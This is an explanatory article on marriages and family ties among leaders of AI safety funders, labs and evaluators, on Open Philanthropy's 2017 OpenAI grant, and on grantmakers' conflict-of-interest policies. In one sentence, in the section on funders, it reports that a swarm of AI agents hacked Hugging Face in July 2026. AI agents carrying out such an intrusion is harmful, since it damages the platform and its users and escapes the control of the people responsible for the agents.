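# Marital and family ties among leaders of AI safety funders, labs and evaluators

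## The people, the organisations and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. The field is small. In *A Field Guide to AI Safety*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk, Piper put the number of people working to make very powerful AI systems do what their creators want at more than 100 and fewer than 1,000. Some of the field's leading figures are related by blood or marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and ran it for years, is married to Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic. Her brother Dario is Anthropic's chief executive, and Karnofsky has worked there since January 2025. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI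 models. She is married to Paul Christiano, who in September 2026 joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Such ties matter because the field relies on some of these organisations to check the others.

### Funders, labs and evaluators

A funder is a foundation, grantmaking body or donor that pays for AI safety research, policy work or model testing. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been one of the largest since 2015, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page from Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. Its main donors are a married couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given away, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Because both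 spouses are donors, their marriage does not require either to judge a funding request from the other.

A frontier lab, such as Anthropic, is a company that builds the most capable AI models. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in their Fortune article *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that the Amodei siblings and other early OpenAI employees left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was growing too commercial and neglecting safety research.

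An evaluator is an organisation outside the labs that tests their models or reviews their safety claims. The one mentioned most often below is METR, which began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit Christiano founded. He later sat on METR's board, but *Paul Christiano*, a page on METR's website, now lists him as no longer affiliated. The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

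Donors and foundations generally fund the evaluator, and labs give it access to their models, sometimes before the public can use them. The evaluator sets the models tasks, measures what they can do and publishes the results, which labs, governments and the public can use to judge the risk. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts model access and free tokens (in effect, prepaid use of the models) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

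One recent case links a funder, a safety research organisation and a lab. When a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, an outside safety research organisation, to help analyse the breach. Smith notes that the funder Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get its start and had given it $36 million the previous November.

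Money from AI lab employees may soon pass through funders to the organisations that evaluate those labs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both planned to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their staff rich. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for the donations that would follow. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." METR refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, but money that employees give to a funder without instructions, and that the funder later grants to an evaluator, is harder to classify.

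### A grant officer and her husband

The vocabulary of conflicts of interest is easiest to follow in an invented case. Mara works at a foundation, where she looks into possible grants and recommends for or against them. Funders often call this job "grant investigator". She receives a request for $400,000 from a small model-testing firm. Her husband, Tom, runs the firm, draws his salary from it and owns a quarter of the shares.

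Mara has a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest or loyalty that could influence an official decision, or could reasonably appear to. The public summary of Open Philanthropy's policy likewise covers "an actual or perceived conflict" between private interests and official duties. Mara's conflict is actual, because her household gains if she recommends the grant. She has it before she does anything, and would still have it if Tom's firm were the best applicant and she scored it completely fairly. Saying that someone has a conflict describes their position and does not accuse them of wrongdoing.

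If Tom instead applies to another department, where a colleague Mara hardly knows makes the decision from a separate budget, Mara's job gives her no way to help him. A disappointed rival who learns of the marriage may still wonder whether she put in a word, and the suspicion is reasonable because the rival cannot see how the decision was made. This is a perceived conflict of interest, and it can seriously damage a foundation's standing even when the decision was sound.

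Disclosure means telling others about the conflict, either internally or publicly. If Mara tells her manager, that is internal disclosure. Her colleagues can discount her opinion, but nobody outside can tell whether they did. If the foundation mentions the marriage on the page announcing the grant, that is public disclosure, and rivals and reporters can judge for themselves. Open Philanthropy used to disclose publicly but since August 2017 has mostly disclosed only internally, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, a newsletter column about a rival of Anthropic, has a plain example of public disclosure near the top, where the columnist writes, "My boyfriend works at Anthropic."

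Recusal goes further. Mara recuses herself if she takes no part in the decision: she does not score the application, attend the meeting or tell the colleague who takes over what she thinks of it. The OpenAI Foundation announced a real one when Christiano joined its board. He is also a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and in that job he is to stay out of all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. (The conflict there lies between his two posts. It has nothing to do with his marriage.)

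Recusal works less well for the head of an organisation than for someone in the middle of it. If the head of a foundation steps aside when her husband applies for a grant, the colleague who takes over the decision still reports to her and knows the applicant is her husband. Open Philanthropy's examples of a conflict of interest include supervising the person who investigates a grant to one's romantic partner, so grantmakers are familiar with this problem.

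The last kind is imputed interest, where a relative's stake counts as one's own. Mara owns no shares in Tom's firm, but under many rules his quarter counts as hers, and she must disclose it or step aside. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025), for instance, bars employees from playing a substantial part in negotiating or approving certain research agreements if a near relative has a significant stake in the outcome. Much depends on who counts as a relative. MIT's policy on research conflicts defines family as a spouse or domestic partner and dependent children, which leaves out brothers and sisters. Under that definition, Daniela Amodei's Anthropic shares would count as Karnofsky's, but her brother's shares would not be attributed to either of them.

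### Money, loyalty and private information

A family tie could affect a decision in three separate ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Shared money is the simplest route from a family tie to a conflict of interest. Husbands and wives usually live off common funds, so whatever enriches one enriches the other. Karnofsky has written that his wife owns significant equity in Anthropic, so a decision that raised the company's value would also raise his household's wealth. Rule-writers tend to start with shares and salaries because they can be counted. But shared money matters much less outside marriage, since adult siblings seldom share a bank account, and in some cases hardly any money is at stake. When Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders to enrich. Daniela Amodei, then engaged to Karnofsky,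 did not yet work there, though her brother did. Cliffipedia's *Daniela Amodei*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry, lists her at the payments company Stripe until 2018. If the family tie influenced that grant at all, shared money can only have been a small part of the reason.

Personal loyalty can bias judgment even when no money is involved. People want a wife or a brother to do well, and they may dread an argument at home or have heard one side of a dispute so often that it seems neutral. A tester at a nonprofit that takes no money from the labs could still hesitate over a report that embarrasses a husband's employer. Someone anxious to look fair may instead treat a relative's organisation more harshly than a stranger's. Financial records won't show either bias, and a rule about imputed shares will miss both.

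The remaining route is access to private information. Evaluators handle a lot of it. METR (2026) describes receiving unreleased models and proprietary information from developers, and sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed even within the organisation. Funders see applicants' plans and budgets, and directors see contracts. Sharing such information more widely than its owner intended can cause harm even if nobody's judgment is biased.

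The best-documented example comes from outside Open Philanthropy's circle. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023. She and Musk have four children, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The eldest, twins, were born in 2021. Gold writes in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, a report for CNN, that Zilis served as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023. Passing messages is not improper in itself, and OpenAI's leaders took part in the exchange. Still, the case shows why recusal is a weak remedy when information can pass through a personal tie, since a director who abstains from a vote may already have read the papers for it.

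### Relatives, friends and people who agree

Close friends, past employers and mentors can cloud a person's judgment, as relatives can, and Open Philanthropy asks its grant investigators to declare all of these ties. Family ties differ mainly in that outsiders can verify them. A marriage or engagement usually has a date and often brings shared finances, whereas friendship comes in degrees, with no agreed point at which it becomes close enough to matter. People also cannot easily suspend a family tie for the length of a grant decision.

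Some close ties fall outside the category, which covers marriage, engagement, siblings, in-laws and having children together. Mathews and Goldman report that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were once roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela, while engaged, lived with Dario. Sharing a house is not a family tie, though it may well carry as much influence as being someone's cousin. The Platformer columnist's relationship with a boyfriend would also fall outside the category, as does holding two posts at once. Redwood Research's web page *Ajeya Cotra* lists her as a board member and describes her as leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical safety research, an overlap that would raise the same questions whatever her marital status.

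If shared beliefs counted as a conflict of interest, hardly any grant would be free of one, because foundations exist to back people whose aims they share. One reason Open Philanthropy gave for its 2017 grant to OpenAI was that OpenAI's leadership "appears to be highly value-aligned with us".

In a field this small, the influence of family ties is hard to separate from that of shared beliefs. Piper places Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano within a single school of thought about AI risk, and adds that Christiano became interested in the problem independently. People often marry colleagues whose outlook they already share. So when a funder agrees with his wife's company, that is poor evidence that the marriage caused the agreement, but it doesn't show that the marriage had no influence.

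### The ties on the public record

The table below includes a tie only if the people themselves, their organisations or established news outlets have made it public. It excludes gossip and guesses based on surnames, addresses or photographs. An entry is not evidence about anyone's motives.

This rule protects people's privacy but makes the record somewhat less complete. It over-represents famous people, whose marriages make news, and Open Philanthropy's circle, because that organisation once routinely published its staff's relationships. Open Philanthropy has since taken most of those notices down. A funder or lab that never disclosed anything would appear in such a table to have fewer conflicts of interest than one that did.

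| People | Relation | Posts | Years in which the posts overlapped | Made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei | Engaged by March 2017, married August 2017 | He: head of Open Philanthropy; OpenAI board 2017–2021; Anthropic staff from January 2025. She: OpenAI 2018–2020; then president of Anthropic | OpenAI, 2018–2020; Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, from 2021 until he left the funder; both at Anthropic, since January 2025 | Open Philanthropy; Mathews and Goldman |
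| Dario and Daniela Amodei | Brother and sister | Both at OpenAI, then chief executive and president of Anthropic | OpenAI, 2018–2020; Anthropic, since its founding | Mathews and Goldman |
| Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei | Brothers-in-law since August 2017 | Karnofsky: as above. Amodei: OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017; then head of Anthropic | OpenAI, 2017–2020; Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, from 2021 until Karnofsky left the funder; both at Anthropic, since January 2025 | Open Philanthropy; Mathews and Goldman |
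| Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra | Married by 2023 | He: OpenAI 2017–2021; ARC; METR board (former); US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI; OpenAI Foundation board. She: Open Philanthropy from 2016; now METR | Open Philanthropy with ARC and then the government institute, 2023–2025; METR with the OpenAI Foundation board, since September 2026 | Piper |
| Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis | Four children together, the eldest born in 2021 | He: head of Tesla; founder of his own AI company in 2023. She: OpenAI board 2020–2023; Neuralink executive | Her OpenAI board seat and his companies, 2021–2023, counted from the birth of the twins | Fortune; Gold |
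| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Married | Founders and main donors of Open Philanthropy | Since its launch | Smith |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Smith traces Open Philanthropy to 2011, when it was called GiveWell Labs, while Mathews and Goldman say it started in 2017. The 2017 date cannot be right, because Open Philanthropy records that Cotra joined its staff in July 2016. The month Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy is also unclear. According to the Harvard profile, he worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and Smith lists Berger as chief executive from 2023.

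The date of Christiano and Cotra's marriage is uncertain. Cotra also worked at Open Philanthropy throughout Christiano's time at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2021, but the dated evidence of their marriage is Piper's 2023 article, so their entry in the table starts in that year. According to her METR staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*, she led the funder's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on its AI strategy in 2025, before moving to METR.

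## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. As part of the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed the engagement in its public write-up of the grant.

OpenAI was then fifteen months old and still a nonprofit. By July it had 55 employees, according to a message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence released through Elon Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own blog posts. In the same message, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, estimated that hardware for the coming year would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run. The grant, at $10 million a year, was large relative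 to those costs.

### Who decided, and who was tied to whom

Open Philanthropy's disclosure of these relationships is available here only second-hand, from readers who quoted it in online discussions of the grant. According to them, Open Philanthropy stated that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister. Mathews and Goldman confirm that Dario lived in the house, but the quoted disclosure is the only source for Christiano living there.

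The same readers preserved Open Philanthropy's description of how the grant came about. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with its own proposal. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to OpenAI's leaders, and consulted Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and other organisations, including other AI labs.

| Step | Who acted | Known ties to OpenAI's staff |
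|---|---|---|
| First approach | OpenAI's leaders | They were the applicant |
| Investigation | A grant investigator whose name is not public | Unknown |
| Technical advice | Open Philanthropy's advisers, who included Dario Amodei and Christiano | Both worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky; Dario was his fiancée's brother |
| Recommendation | Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky | Engaged to Dario's sister; shared a house with both researchers |
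| Money | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors | No family tie on the public record |
| Board seat | Karnofsky | As above |

Open Philanthropy referred to its technical advisers collectively when it described consulting them, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano advised on this grant. If they did, Open Philanthropy was asking two OpenAI employees whether to fund OpenAI. They would have known more than almost anyone about OpenAI's research, so a funder could reasonably consult them as OpenAI staff, but not as its own advisers.

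Nobody has reported that Karnofsky, Amodei or Christiano recused himself from any part of the decision, though a funder can arrange a recusal without announcing it. Karnofsky may well have left the investigation to someone else, but that person would have worked for him, and he took the board seat himself. Open Philanthropy could have kept its influence over OpenAI and removed the most awkward tie by proposing a different director.

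### Daniela Amodei was still at Stripe

Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky's future wife, did not yet work at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant in 2017. Her career profile on The Org and Fortune's profile of her both date her move from Stripe to OpenAI to 2018.

Karnofsky's conflict of interest in March 2017 therefore came mostly from loyalty to his future brother-in-law and another housemate. He would have had nothing to declare under a rule that covered only the finances of a spouse and dependent children.

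The financial conflict arose later, in 2018, when Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, joined OpenAI while he was on its board. According to Fortune's profile, she started as an engineering manager and vice president of people, then became senior vice president of safety and policy. Some critics of the grant link it to her appointment, which they say raised the family's income and probably helped the Amodeis win over investors when they started Anthropic.

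The order of events only modestly supports that argument. She arrived at least nine months after the grant, and her background suited a management job. At Stripe, according to The Org, she had led three teams totaling 26 people. No public evidence links her hiring to the grant or shows that Karnofsky was involved in it. Still, whoever hired her almost certainly knew that her husband was a director, and the board could have helped protect her from suspicion by publishing how it handled the appointment.

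### Four years on the board

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from tax filings and archived web pages in November 2023, is the best public record of Karnofsky's service. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. Musk left in February 2018, which by Loeber's count reduced the board to four: Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. (Loeber could not establish when the sixth director, Chris Clark, had left.) Two outsiders joined that March and April. For a while in 2018, the year OpenAI hired his wife, Daniela Amodei, Karnofsky therefore held about a quarter of the votes on the board that oversaw her bosses.

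Money became a much larger part of the conflict in March 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced in *OpenAI LP* that it was creating a company whose investors and employees could earn a return, capped at 100 times the investment for the first investors. The nonprofit's board would control the company. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision on payouts.

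The announcement lists Karnofsky among five directors who were not employees and does not mention directors' spouses. His wife was on OpenAI's staff, and he later publicly disclosed that she owned equity in the company. If OpenAI treated a spouse's shares as the director's own, he would have counted as a director with a stake and lost his vote on payouts. If it considered only shares in a director's own name, he could have voted on payments that would enrich his household. OpenAI has not said which interpretation it used or when she acquired the equity, and there is no public record of how he voted.

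The hardest moment probably came when the Amodeis left. Willison's *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report, attributed to three people familiar with the matter, that a senior scientist who went on to form Anthropic had gone to OpenAI's board with other researchers to try to push Altman out, and that they left after failing. The quoted passage does not name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei. Karnofsky was a director throughout this period. If the report is right and the scientist was Amodei, he asked a board that included his brother-in-law to remove the chief executive, in a dispute that ended with Karnofsky's wife leaving as well.

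No account has emerged of whether Karnofsky recused himself, argued for his relatives or argued against them. The attempt was a clearer case for recusal than the grant, because a director in that position has to choose between his family and the person running the organisation, and whichever way he votes, the losing side has reason to doubt him. It has attracted far less comment than the grant, perhaps because it became public only in 2023, two years after he left the board.

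### Why he left

Karnofsky's wife left OpenAI in late 2020, but he was still a director at the end of that year. Loeber dates Karnofsky's resignation to the autumn of 2021 and notes that there was no press release. OpenAI removed his name from the list of directors on its website between October and November.

According to Loeber, who gives no source, Karnofsky cited a potential conflict because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. This explanation is likely to be true, since it fits the dates and an online commenter recalled Karnofsky giving the same reason in an informal discussion. However, no resignation letter or statement from the time has surfaced to confirm it.

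Even if the reason is right, it doesn't explain the period from about the start of 2021 until that autumn, when Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI and married to a founder of a rival lab. Much of what a director reads would be useful to a new competitor. There is no evidence that Karnofsky passed anything on. OpenAI might have limited what it showed him, or he might have stayed away from meetings, but neither he nor OpenAI has described any such arrangement.

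The original agreement does not explain the delay either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karnofsky said the grant gave Open Philanthropy a board seat "for a few years", and a reader's comment on Loeber's chronology puts the term at three. A three-year term would have ended in the spring of 2020. He seems to have stayed on for another year and a half with no grant agreement requiring OpenAI to keep him.

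Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his replacement. The same commenter objected that Karnofsky could have nominated her but had no power to appoint her after the three years ended. Loeber also saw "a hint of corporate conflict" in the 2023 board, because Open Philanthropy was linked to Anthropic through people who remained. By then the connection came from past jobs and shared funding, which are much weaker ties than marriage.

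### Criticism of the grant, and the replies

Most critics in the online discussions did not call the grant corrupt. One wrote that arrangements like this damage trust in the institutions involved, set a bad example and make it harder for people with serious concerns to get a hearing. This critic proposed that funders avoid even the appearance of impropriety, so that outsiders need not work out how suspicious each grant is. Another accepted that Karnofsky sincerely believed the grant would do good, but saw a problem in that sincerity. In this critic's view, whether to fund OpenAI in 2017 was a close call with potentially enormous consequences, and when a decision is that uncertain, a slight wish to see a relative's organisation do well can settle it without the person noticing.

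The second argument seems to me stronger than the first. A little bias wouldn't change a funder's decision about a clearly excellent applicant, but reasonable people disagreed, and still do, about whether giving OpenAI more money made the world safer.

Open Philanthropy voluntarily disclosed the engagement, the shared house and the advisers' jobs. Its critics learned nearly everything they know about the 2017 ties from Open Philanthropy itself. Its defenders can point to this openness, though it stopped publishing most such notices that August. Because the disclosure accompanied a decision already made, it allowed outsiders to discount Open Philanthropy's judgment but could not improve that judgment.

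A second defence is the grant's purpose, since Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI and not from the money alone. Karnofsky likewise said on the podcast that much of the point was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare for it, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had also set good precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned his family in that exchange.

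If Open Philanthropy's aim was influence, the personal ties may have helped. A funder with friends inside a young laboratory hears about problems early and can reach people there easily. But the same friendships make it harder to judge whether the laboratory deserves the money, or to stop funding it, so Open Philanthropy had reason to distrust its own judgment. The deal seems to have reflected the benefits of these ties but not this concern.

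Some evidence also suggests that the deal did not depend on the family at all. In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk a list of five people, including Moskovitz, who might govern the lab he had in mind. So Altman was interested in Open Philanthropy's main donor well before Dario Amodei could have made an introduction from inside OpenAI.

### What the money changed

Some years later, Moskovitz commented on the grant on the online forum of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement with which Open Philanthropy is associated. After reviewing messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, he saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round of money sooner than 2019, or that its other backers would have given more. He hoped Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed the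 race to build powerful AI, and he was "quite skeptical" that it had sped the race up.

OpenAI had been running for over a year when the grant came, so the grant's effect depends on how much further the extra money let it go. One commenter compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those invented numbers, a lab with no other money would get 30 draws from the grant and a 26% chance of at least one success. A lab that already had $100 million would have a 63% chance without the grant and 73% with it, so the $30 million mattered less the more money OpenAI had from other backers.

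Moskovitz argued that OpenAI was rich, since its founding donors, including Musk, had in theory committed up to $1 billion. The emails make that promise look less certain than he suggests. In November 2015 Musk told his co-founders that he would cover whatever others did not provide. In September 2017 he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until its leaders committed to staying, which made the $30 million grant worth more than it had appeared to be in March. Two days later Altman saw a way to raise tens of millions of dollars in donations but was unsure about more, though Brockman and Sutskever believed that hundreds of millions were possible.

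Moskovitz was also defending a grant made with his own money, and he relied partly on the recollection of the man whose judgment was in question. His account deserves weight because he saw the correspondence, but it is not an independent review.

He could say less about the board seat, citing uncertainty over what he could legally share. He said only that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The lawsuit has revealed one concrete instance. On 22 September 2017, a month after Karnofsky's wedding, Shivon Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by a plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and had possibly offered a larger sum if it stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky had made no firm commitment.

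This is hearsay at two removes. If it is accurate, Karnofsky used his position to oppose a change that would probably have given OpenAI's staff, including his new brother-in-law, shares in the company. That would fit Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for wanting the board seat much better than it would fit a wish to enrich his relatives. OpenAI dropped the plan that month but adopted a version of it eighteen months later, while Karnofsky was still on the board.

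## How Open Philanthropy and similar grantmakers handle personal relationships

Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing notices about personal relationships in August 2017, the month Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, but no public evidence links the two events. It has removed most of the old notices from its website. The notice about Karnofsky's engagement, on the page announcing the OpenAI grant, is one of the few it kept.

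### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Open Philanthropy still requires grant investigators who know an applicant personally to tell the people who approve grants. The approvers consider the relationship before deciding. Investigators who are unsure whether a relationship matters should mention it anyway. Open Philanthropy does not rule these grants out, because its investigators often have strong connections in the fields they fund. It believes that refusing everyone they know would make it miss some of its best opportunities.

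Open Philanthropy discussed social ties to applicants in an essay on "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. It admitted that these ties greatly raise the risk of losing objectivity, but said that avoiding such situations too strictly would be worse.

This explains why a funder might back people its staff know, but not why it would keep the relationships private, since Open Philanthropy had until then funded such people and published the relationships. Open Philanthropy said it made the change because some notices "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and grantees". It also said that its thinking had changed about what information is important to share. It kept a few notices where people had already discussed the relationship publicly, or where readers needed it to understand the basic case for the grant,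 and it may still publish one if that would help other donors.

Privacy is a good reason not to disclose some relationships. An applicant who once dated an investigator can fairly expect a funder not to publish that on its website, and a junior researcher who needs the money is in no position to object. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a marriage between two senior people, which is usually public knowledge. Open Philanthropy could have continued publishing such marriages and kept other relationships private, but its policy does not distinguish between them.

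Critics object that outsiders can no longer check whether a given decision might be biased. One wrote, in an online discussion of another fund's rules, that the change made Open Philanthropy's work significantly less trustworthy for this reason. The same critic conceded that Open Philanthropy mainly advises a handful of donors, who can ask for private details and have a lot of influence over it. A fund that collects money from the public owes more disclosure, much as a publicly traded company owes more than a private one.

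That comparison works for Moskovitz and Tuna, who can look after their own money. It leaves out rival applicants, who may lose a grant to an investigator's friend, and everyone who treats Open Philanthropy's support as a sign that an organisation is sound.

### From the investigator's list to a remedy

For years, Open Philanthropy's disclosure policy was public but its wider conflict-of-interest policy was not, as Kaufman found in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* (2023), a survey of what organisations in the effective altruism movement had published. Kaufman disclosed that his wife sat on the board of GiveWell, one of the organisations he covered. In April 2024 an Open Philanthropy employee commented on the survey that a summary of the wider policy was now public. Karnofsky no longer ran the organisation by then, so the summary does not establish which procedure applied to him.

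Mara is the invented grant investigator whose husband, Tom, runs a small model-testing firm and owns a quarter of it. Under the procedure summarized on Open Philanthropy's website in 2025, her case would go as follows.

1. Mara keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that could overlap with her grants. Tom goes on it as family. His shares probably belong there too, although the summary does not spell out whether a spouse's holdings count as her own.
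2. She updates the list at least once a year and should add new conflicts as they arise, but the timing is partly up to her. If she had met Tom in February and waited until the following January to list him, her colleagues could have approved a grant to his firm in between without knowing.
3. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and, where appropriate, Mara herself. It then draws up a second list of "material conflicts" on which she has to act.
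4. For each of these the legal team chooses a remedy. It can have Mara tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer to evaluate the grant, or have her recuse herself from the investigation. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether another suitable reviewer is available, and how great the risk is of bias or of seeming unfair.
5. When Tom's firm applies, and again when its grant comes up for renewal, Mara must make sure that her manager and any other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

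The summary does not make recusal automatic for anyone, even a wife investigating her husband's firm. If Mara were the only person on the staff who understood model testing, the legal team could leave her in charge of the investigation and ask an outsider to review the result. That may be sensible for a single grant. In a small field, though, experts are scarce and likely to be married to each other, so this approach tends to produce weak remedies where strong ones matter most.

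Telling the approvers about a relationship gives especially little protection. In the process Coefficient Giving describes, the investigator works up a proposal with the applicant and submits it for conditional approval, a stage that often takes only a week or two. Approvers who know about Mara's relationship with Tom can discount her enthusiasm, but they can't easily tell which awkward questions she never asked him.

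The procedure also relies on people reporting their own conflicts. To encourage this, Open Philanthropy promises never to hold over-disclosure against anyone, and it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. The process is less clear when the chief executive has the conflict. The legal team then has to consult "leadership", which the chief executive heads, and the summary mentions no role for the board or anyone else outside management.

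### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Conflict of Interest Policy* repeats most of the old summary word for word, including a leftover reference to "the OP team". It keeps the investigator's list, the yearly update and all three remedies.

The current summary omits the examples given in the 2025 version, which divided conflicts into one-off situations and continuing relationships. The first example of a continuing conflict was a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. Examples of one-off conflicts included buying the office's holiday gifts from a spouse's company and referring a relative for a job. The definition of a conflict hasn't changed, and investigators must still list family and romantic partners, so a spouse who runs a grantee remains covered. But the examples were the plainest statement of this for staff and outsiders, and the current summary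 also omits the explicit warning about supervising someone who investigates a grant to one's partner.

Some of the wording about remedies has softened. The legal team used to list actions that investigators had to take, but now it "recommends mitigation measures". The change may be only stylistic, because the next lines of the 2026 policy still refer to required steps and to requiring an investigator to step aside. The disclosure duty now explicitly covers everyone who investigates or recommends grants, which could include senior staff who never investigate grants themselves.

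The main addition is that Coefficient Giving generally discourages staff from serving on nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees and potential grantees, though it allows this under certain conditions. Directors owe a duty of loyalty to the organisation and often have to keep its information confidential, and Coefficient Giving warns that both obligations can conflict with a staff member's job. It suggests that staff attend as board observers or simply give detailed feedback instead.

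In 2017 Open Philanthropy made a board seat central to its agreement with OpenAI, so this is a considerable change. An observer normally has no vote and does not owe the grantee a director's duty of loyalty. But observers usually hear much of what directors hear, so the advice does less to stop private information from passing between spouses.

### Recusal at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is another grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. It relies on outside donors, and a committee of part-time managers votes on its grants. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) published a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the fund and invited criticism.

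The draft was far more specific than anything Open Philanthropy has published. It required managers to recuse themselves if the applicant was a close relative, a current romantic or sexual partner, or a partner from the past year. A manager who shared a house with an applicant could still vote, but the fund had to disclose the living arrangement publicly if it made the grant. The same rule applied if a manager's partner worked for the applicant.

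If Mara sat on this committee, she would lose her vote on an application from Tom. If Tom were an ordinary engineer at the firm, this draft alone would let her vote and have the fund publish the relationship. The broader draft policy it was meant to supplement was stricter. It treated any organisation that employed a manager's partner or close relative as the manager's own, and barred the manager from decisions about it except to argue against the grant.

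The fund did not generally plan to make recusals public, so its readers would have learned about managers' housemates and former partners but seldom about their spouses. This has some logic, because a recused manager has no vote to explain. But donors would have had to take the most important recusals on trust.

Several readers thought the draft required recusal too rarely. Its defenders replied that often only one or two managers understood a project well enough to judge it, and those managers were the most likely to know the applicant. The committee could spend at most about an hour together on each grant. If the expert stepped aside, the others would have to take the expert's word or turn down a good project. One critic answered that if the conflicted manager decides the outcome either way, the policy has achieved nothing. Another pointed out that a recused manager can still supply information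 while the others decide.

The defenders had a fair point about a part-time committee, but it does not apply well to Open Philanthropy. One of them accepted that an organisation might be able to recuse its expert and have a colleague learn the case from scratch if its staff could spend hundreds of hours talking to each other. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with full-time investigators, is much closer to that description.

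The fund's parent organisation, EA Funds, shared a working version of its internal policy in January 2022, according to Kaufman. By default, managers recused themselves from both the discussion and the vote if they had a romantic relationship, close friendship or close working relationship with an applicant, or shared a home with one. They also gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely, though colleagues could still ask for their opinion. If nobody else could judge the application, the fund would try to pass it to another grantmaker. If that failed, it preferred an evaluation by a manager with a conflict to no evaluation.

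This version handles a boss's conflict of interest better than Open Philanthropy's summary does. A chair with a conflict reports it to the executive director and hands oversight of the grant to someone else, such as the chair of another fund. Like Open Philanthropy, the fund cut back on public disclosure, and managers no longer had to report conflicts or recusals publicly. Practice was also somewhat looser than the written default. The head of EA Funds later wrote that when managers were unsure, the advice was often to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote.

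### GiveWell kept its public list

GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, helped to create Open Philanthropy. The two split in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), two months before Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships. GiveWell continued to publish them. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013), last updated in May 2025, covers social, romantic, family and financial ties between its staff and the organisations it funds, and various ties involving its board and advisers.

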